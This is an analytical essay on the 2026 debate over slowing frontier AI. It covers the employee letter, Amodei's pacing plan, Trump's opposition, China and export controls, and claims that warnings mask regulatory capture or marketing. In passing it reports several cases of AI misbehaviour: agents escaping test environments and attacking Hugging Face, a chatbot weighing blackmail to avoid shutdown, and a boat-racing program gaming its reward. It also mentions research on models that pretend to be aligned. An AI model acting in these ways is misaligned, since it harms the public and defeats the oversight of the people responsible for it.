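The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 tried to sound calm. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" if automated research makes AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

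The 1,224 signers were a small share of the industry. On the first evening they included 546 people at Anthropic (about 10% of its workforce), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit (about 2%). The percentages come from a count based on LinkedIn profiles, which thezvi reproduces. But many of the signers were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

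thezvi attributes the turnout to careful wording. The drafters asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. Soares disliked this last choice. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that break out of test environments, as OpenAI's had just done, while signers would mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was right, since a blunter text would have lost many signatures. Critics who accuse advocates of inflating the danger to win support have trouble explaining this episode, in which the drafters played it down to win support. They could more fairly accuse the drafters of being vague.

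The signers also accepted part of the unilateral disarmament argument. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why they wanted an international effort.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with them in The Wall Street Journal. Semafor reports that he was surprised to find the debate "so filled with doom". He combined this complaint about fear with his worry about concentrated power, and did not use China to support either point.

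Senator Bernie Sanders was much blunter than the petitioners. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he wrote in a letter to Zuckerberg, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. Each company had said it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control. Sanders asked the three men to keep their word and threatened that the Senate would act if they did not. Axios thought such a law unlikely to pass in that Congress. Appealing to the companies' own promises was clever, because Sanders did not have to rely on a forecast. But the promises were conditional, and a company can always reply that its systems have not become that risky yet.

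Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. More than 100 million people or accounts viewed his post within days, compared with 6.1 million views for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than theirs. He attributes the larger audience to timing, since the public had turned against data centers earlier in the year, and to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

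His former colleagues' replies are more informative, because they could confirm or deny what he said about their beliefs. Coxon had written that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and several of them confirmed this. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their agreement makes it hard to argue that Coxon misrepresented the mood inside the company, but they could all be wrong about the danger.

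The resignation also moved some politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked even technical standards for AI in May 2025, called the risk "scary as hell".

### Amodei's three steps and Trump's reply

In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on September 12, Amodei explains why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. AI models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and studying them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

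He also made a frightening forecast. If agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face became more capable, they might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike most estimates of p(doom), this forecast has a deadline, September 2027 at the latest. But he wrote only that this could happen, so if it doesn't happen by then, that would be evidence against his forecast but wouldn't disprove it.

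His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that the evaluators there would get desks, badges and company laptops. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments because competition law makes some such agreements difficult. Third, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

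Sinha questions the comparison with bank supervisors that Amodei uses to support the first step. The government employs bank examiners, whereas an AI company would invite its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they publish. This difference is a good reason to put the evaluators under a public body, as the second step would allow.

Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. None of these statements committed anyone to a particular speed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's support is especially hard to interpret because, according to The New Indian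 Express, he, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had each phoned President Trump in August and persuaded him to drop a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs.

Trump rejected the plan while he was in Ireland, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 14 he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just taken. Altman did make one indirect reply, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto admires this reply in *The AI Industry Has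 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Trump repeated his slogan on September 21. He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He was making both of the usual arguments, that the people who gave the warnings were conspirators and that heeding them would hand victory to China.

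If only one country can win, as Trump's slogan implies, neither has much reason to accept a deal that might leave it second. But his policy was milder than his words. Soon after the speech, technology leaders had lunch at the White House and signed an AI safety accord that thezvi, in *AI #188*, calls "morally binding". It allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to bring in embedded evaluators. So within weeks of denouncing the plan, the White House had endorsed its first step and the less controversial part of its second, though only as voluntary measures.

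### From principles to a yardstick

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have followed the rules. Anthropic has already taken some steps toward these principles voluntarily, but he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

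thezvi approves of the principles but fears that companies could satisfy the first two on paper. A developer that wants to hide a problem can write a risk report that reveals very little. He also says that the evaluators have not received the full access they were promised in September, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will do a great deal of good, and he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. That would remove the first reason, so Amodei would have to defend his position with the other two. He would probably still say no, but his answer would show how much of his case against a pause depends on China.

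Pacing also needs some way to measure progress. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

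OpenAI's figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies then train their models further, often by trial and error on particular tasks. This can make a model far better at hacking, for example, without improving its perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss some dangerous progress.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, goes further and argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pace" to "pause" as a goal. The problem is worse between countries. Amodei models his speed limit on the American–Soviet arms limitation talks, but satellites could count the missiles those talks covered. Sinha points out that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

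### How Amodei uses the China argument

Amodei agrees with much of what opponents of regulation say about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he sides with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and says that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". His reasons are that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully avoiding, and that if they got away with it, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

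This was not a concession to Trump. Anthropic had already argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

Bessent sees the danger of a Chinese lead as a reason not to slow down at all, but Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. If they slow down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. To widen the lead, he asks for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and against Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, better protection against theft, and a crackdown on unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years and give both sides more room to negotiate.

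Of the disarmament argument's four premises, Amodei accepts that losing the lead would be terrible and that China will not stop just because America does. He denies that a slowdown has to be large relative to the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacks the plan largely as if it were a pause, but Amodei included a limit on the slowdown to meet that objection.

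In June, however, David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half. Amodei wants an extra year or two. By his own rule, American companies would use up that lead before the first year was over unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Export controls would help only gradually, while the disaster he fears could come within 12 months. So his plan depends at first on something he does not control, either a quick agreement with Beijing or the tendency of Chinese labs to follow American ones.

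Amodei favors tougher chip controls on China than Trump does. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that both want to keep China from catching up, but that Trump has been open to selling it Nvidia's H200 chips and has held back from harsher action on smuggling and distillation. In November Amodei endorsed three export-control bills. 80,000 Hours uses the same facts to rebut the China argument, saying that Chinese labs keep up only with American help. If "every month counts", as Sacks says, cutting off that help protects the American lead without requiring anyone to skip a safety test.

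Some critics suspect that toughness on China is a way to win support for wider regulation. A columnist in The Daily Wire calls export controls a "rhetorical cudgel" that Anthropic uses for this purpose. The same columnist wants to close loopholes in the controls and defend American models against distillation, so the disagreement is about the other rules Anthropic supports.

### Advocates who reject the race

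Hyams thinks advocates should not make the China argument. He calls it "a self-serving con" because its loudest proponents have money in AI and because the administration that warns about China also reopened chip sales to it. Neither fact shows that the argument is false. His better point is that much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models, so Chinese companies would probably slow down if American ones did. If he is right, Amodei's budget is larger than it looks.

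Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's case vague, since a country that leads in benchmarks may be behind in factories, drones or cyber defense. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then assuming that China's AI will obey its government. Amodei has an answer, since he lists loss of control and military domination as separate dangers, and the second arises only if China avoids the first. Bauschard's remaining worry, which is harder to answer, is that China might see a very large American lead as a reason to act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can.

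Other advocates object that talking about China this way makes an agreement less likely. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci wrote that a government is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose. China's foreign ministry did accuse Amodei of "fearmongering". But harsh words do not always prevent agreements. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles.

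Amodei's policies may be a bigger obstacle to a deal with China than his language. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that China would like export controls removed if the United States wants its cooperation. Salib proposes using the threat of throttling China's progress as a bargaining tool. This is compatible with tight controls now, but only if the United States is willing to relax them later in return for a deal. An American government that thinks "whoever wins AI wins" would find it very hard to relax them.

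Sinha makes a related point with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control of AI would be, and how sure the countries are that the prize exists. In some conditions both countries pause, and in others both race. In another case, which resembles the stag hunt, both would like to pause but neither trusts the other. In the case closest to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the country behind it races to catch up.

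In this model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it loses its chips. Sinha therefore thinks Amodei has his priorities backwards, because he spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. Amodei could reply that he doesn't need to stop China from sprinting if he can make it sprint slowly. Slowing China works for a while, but evidence that frightens Beijing would help him more in the long run.

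In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) leaves room for agreement, provided that any deal either has strong verification or is so limited that a cheater would not gain a decisive military advantage. He would start with a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, then add safety tests for powerful models, and only later try to limit how fast AI improves itself. Neither country would lose its place in the race by accepting the bioweapons ban, so both could agree to it while they still distrust each other.

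A third group of advocates accepts that the race matters but denies that safety rules affect it much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, agrees that the free world should get powerful AI first, but says the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". That argument works well for testing and disclosure, but not for pacing, which is supposed to slow companies down. Ten months later, Amodei was asking for pacing.

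### Who is on which side now

Altman proposed licenses in 2023 and Anthropic supported SB 53, so the dispute was never quite one between companies that opposed rules and outsiders who wanted them, though people often described it that way before 2026. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly endorsed slower development, and the president was its most prominent opponent.

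The writer Jasmine Sun says in ChinaTalk that many people on the left had distrusted safety researchers, seeing them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies. She thinks Sanders did more than anyone to persuade them that the risk was real and not a marketing trick. Meanwhile, Soares appeared on Tucker Carlson's show, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to advance very quickly, appeared on Joe Rogan's. Opponents of regulation can no longer accurately describe the whole movement as a few effective altruists in Berkeley, although many of its new allies joined because they were angry about data centers.

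Those allies do not all want the same thing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition is driving companies toward recklessness, and he wants regulation. But he does not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the head of the company that is winning the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic regulation, without waiting for an international agreement, may be good. Sanders wants a pause, which Amodei rejects.

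Some of the industry still opposes a slowdown. Huang came out against one two days before Amodei's essay appeared. He regards safety as an engineering problem for the companies to solve, although thezvi observes that he sounds much more cautious when he considers what should happen if they can't. Zuckerberg objected to a few institutions controlling the technology, and a plan devised by the leading labs does not address that objection. Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down, and that companies already have to pay for the harm their models do. His second point is weaker than it sounds, because courts award damages after the harm and no company could pay for the worst outcomes Amodei describes.

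His first point is harder to dismiss. In April, *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) had asked a similar question from the other side of the debate: if Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, why don't the four of them agree to stop making it worse? In September they took less than a day to agree in public that AI should slow down, but by December they had not announced a common limit on its speed.

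## Are the warnings a bid for profit or influence?

When a chief executive calls his own product dangerous but keeps building it, people may suspect that he gains from the warning. Critics have suggested three ways such warnings might be self-interested. They could lead to rules that keep out competitors, make the product look powerful to investors, or come from a network of advocates whom rich donors pay to raise alarm.

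### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve a firm or industry. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen explained it with a story economists tell about Prohibition. "Baptists" campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely believed it was ruining society, and "bootleggers" got rich selling it illegally once it was banned. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are people who believe in existential risk. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI companies and protected it from startups and open-source rivals.

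Andreessen allows that the Baptists may be sincere, and even right, but thinks the bootleggers will still get what they want. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported to curb banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, which shows that big firms can thrive under a law meant to restrain them, though they might have grown just as much without it.

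David Sacks applied the theory to Anthropic on October 14, 2025. In a post on X, quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had just published (Clark, 2025). Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. He says he is "deeply afraid". Clark helps Sacks's case when he tells his audience that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But he asked the public to force AI companies to publish data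 about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, which is unlikely to help those companies form a cartel.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* in The Decoder. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He also said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone.

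Rules usually help big firms by imposing fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $10 million spends half. A company that wanted to use regulation against startups would therefore want the rules to cover them, so one good test of the charge is which coverage thresholds a company supports.

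SB 53 mostly leaves startups out. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies meet both conditions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. Companies with less revenue that train a model this large have lighter duties, but few startups will do so because a training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars or more. New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope.

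Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). The bill's opponents also deserve some of the credit. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that the bill's sponsors made to meet objections, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

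According to the same analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, along with labor, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. If the law protected large AI companies from competition, more of them should have wanted it, but Anthropic was the only major one to support it publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

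Amodei adds that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. But startups that train their own models are competitors, so his argument covers only some of the firms Sacks was worried about. The thresholds are better evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to harm startups, because they protect both those that build on its models and those that train their own.

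A subtler form of regulatory capture would hurt large rivals. Anthropic already published its safety policies, so a law requiring all companies to do so would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had published none. But most other leading companies had also published safety frameworks, and the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is small for any of them.

The charge is stronger against what Anthropic has asked for since. Under its 2026 proposals, a company above certain thresholds would need outside evaluations and could have a release blocked. That could discourage a challenger about to grow past the thresholds, and a firm with a large safety staff would find the process easier.

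The clearest conflict of interest concerns open-weight models, which compete with the closed models Anthropic sells. Anthropic did not sign Jensen Huang's July 2026 letter defending open models, although Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies did. Sacks again accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei answered that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he admitted a ban would protect American labs such as his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

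Instead of a ban, he wanted chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A strict test would probably be harder for an open model to pass, because users can strip its safeguards and its developer can't recall it. Those are safety reasons to treat open models differently, but they also favor Anthropic. The signers had interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

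The charge of regulatory capture fails against the disclosure laws that prompted it, but it is a serious objection to an approval regime. The sensible response is to examine who writes the tests and how much they cost.

### Marketing

GZERO Media described the warnings as marketing in September 2026, just after Amodei called for slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public while spending huge sums, much of them borrowed, on data centers. Talk of all-powerful models excites investors, and a slower pace would suit companies that can't build or finance data centers quickly enough. Andreessen had earlier suggested vanity as another motive, quoting John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

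The two halves of GZERO's argument are hard to reconcile. Investors who believe the talk expect rapid growth, which a slowdown would postpone. A slowdown helps a company only if its rivals slow down too and it has less computing power than they do. Anthropic fits that description fairly well, since it ran so short of computing power in the spring of 2026 that it rented a data center from Elon Musk. But Musk endorsed the slowdown even though he had a data center to rent out.

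Warnings can also be bad for business. Anthropic had publicized its models' skill at hacking before the Commerce Department made the company suspend them in June 2026. Nobody can prove that the warnings led to the order, but a company using warnings as marketing would not want to attract that kind of government attention.

In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic because it would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until then it had been a favored supplier, with a two-year, $200 million Pentagon agreement. Amodei defended the company's "red lines" as a matter of American values, according to Fortune (2026). This is evidence that Anthropic will give up money for something it believes, but only indirect evidence about its warnings of catastrophe, because the dispute was over how the government could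 use AI rather than whether AI might escape control.

A skeptic can reply that the warnings have not hurt sales. In the first nine months of 2025, while Clark and Amodei were describing the dangers, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion. Some customers may well have taken the company's worry about its product as a sign that the product was good.

The theory is less able to explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had already left Google. SiliconANGLE (2023), reporting on Andreessen's essay, mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race. Andreessen's essay links to an article that calls the mathematician Norbert Wiener "the original AI doomer". In 1960, 55 years before OpenAI was founded, Wiener wrote that people who could not easily interfere with a machine had better be sure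 they had given it the right purpose.

Andreessen cites Wiener to show that panics about AI are nothing new. Old warnings like Wiener's can be false alarms, but they could not have been advertisements for AI companies, because those companies did not exist yet.

The people who run Anthropic also began to worry before they founded it. Clark recalls a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no product. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a spot where it could hit the same scoring target repeatedly, so it steered the boat in circles there, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Amodei loved the example because it showed the safety problem in one picture, with a system doing exactly what its designers rewarded but not what they wanted.

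The boat also bears on Andreessen's main argument against the danger itself. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is not alive and has no more goals than a toaster. The racing program was not alive either, yet it persistently pursued the wrong objective. Its behavior shows that something can behave badly without being alive, though not that a future system would be dangerous. Clark says that his fears do not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

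The history shows that companies did not invent the fear to sell AI, but they could still be exploiting a fear they sincerely hold. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes from years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. Shapira thinks that when a careful company builds AI, it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

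If Shapira is right, AI companies have a financial incentive to soften their warnings, the opposite of what Sacks alleges. A company that sells AI gains from saying the danger is large but manageable, and loses from saying nobody should build the product. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, similarly worries that the wider movement may be "too cozy" with AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

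### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks argued that Americans distrust AI because donors have paid to make them distrust it. He called the donors and the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex". His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organizations concerned with existential risk. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of them, from university labs to blogs. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to four men: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed and was later convicted of fraud. She describes the movement as top-down rather than grassroots.

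Much of this is true. The same few donors keep appearing, and they have funded people who advise governments. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reprints reporting by Politico on RAND, which Jason Matheny leads. In April 2023, the month Matheny testified to the Senate, Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. It gave another $10 million for biosecurity in May, and Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. In September he joined the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was also the first funder of Horizon, a fellowship program that places AI specialists in congressional offices. Horizon's director said it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, but did not answer when a reporter asked how much of its money still came from the foundation.

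Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest donors to groups that want regulation, were also early investors in Anthropic, the company that Sacks says would profit from regulation.

The donors have recently begun to pay for publicity as well as research. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One of its paid collaborations got 1.6 million views, while two years of videos on its own channel got about 8,000 in total.

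The best evidence of exaggeration comes from Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety. His video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down was a flop. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the research, but it reflected the main findings less accurately. Paying a creator doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Hank Green, who made a sponsored episode for ControlAI, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone.

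The amount of money depends on what one counts. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explains that her two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it raises them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The money was a gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021. It makes up about half of each larger total, but it is a poor measure of the size of any campaign because it is what the institute received rather than what it has spent on warning people.

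The rest includes technical research that is hard to call propaganda. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave Redwood Research $36.6 million to study how to control AI systems and detect models that only pretend to be aligned. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood's chief scientist to help investigate, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion across all its causes since 2014, and about half of its giving in 2026 goes to global health charities.

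TNW raises a newer problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, their founders, employees and foundations may add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and some of it will fund scrutiny of AI companies. The people doing that scrutiny would then depend on donations that rise and fall with the companies' share prices, which would give them an incentive to be too gentle. This is a better reason for public funding of AI safety research than anything in Sacks's post.

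Sacks also claimed that the money had worked. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of a few American donors. If the donors meant to make the public afraid of extinction, they mostly failed. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

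### The money on the other side

In the speech that angered Sacks, Clark made the reverse of Sacks's accusation, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. He gave no figures, but many have appeared since.

The largest political group on that side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) notes that Andreessen, one of the group's main donors, runs a firm with billions of dollars in AI startups. The group's spokesman said it wanted national rules that would help win the race against China "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". This pitch combines both usual arguments against regulation.

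Leading the Future's rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. By September 2026, Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Public First spent more on the election, over $63 million by its own count compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the group's campaign against Alex Bores. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's primary, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

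Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million himself. Even with this restriction, Anthropic's donations can indirectly support campaigns, because paying for a group's other work frees up the group's remaining money.

Lobbying spending is harder to divide into sides. Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, links the spike in spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that POGO put the total higher, at $7.5 million, because the companies use different accounting methods, and that the three have spent about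 $37 million since the start of 2024. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants AI companies held accountable, was wrong to tell Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Some of that went to lobbying on export controls and child safety, and Meta's and Google's lobbying spending also covers many subjects besides AI.

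| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Donors concerned about existential risk | $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt's totals over many years, including Buterin's $665 million gift |
| Public First | $80 million raised, over $63 million spent | 2026 elections and related advocacy; half the money raised came from Anthropic |
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised, at least $54 million spent | 2026 elections |
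| Meta's political groups | $65 million planned | State elections |
| Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI | About $37 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects since the start of 2024 |

The first row is the largest, which supports Weiss-Blatt's view that the movement is well funded. But it covers a decade or so of research, grants and savings, while the next three cover a single round of elections. In electoral politics the two sides have about the same amount of money, and AI companies or their investors provide much of it on both sides.

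### What a motive can show

Andreessen writes that it isn't enough to identify the people who want regulation and "impugn their motives". But he then questions their motives, saying that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and comparing their movement to a cult. He is right that questioning motives isn't enough, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. If the developer would have given the warning either way, the warning carries no information, and the chance is still 10%. If the developer is twice as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one, the chance rises to about 18%. If giving a warning hurts the developer, so that it is ten times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one, the chance rises to about 53%. A selfish motive can therefore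 make a warning uninformative without making it evidence of safety. Adelstein writes that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

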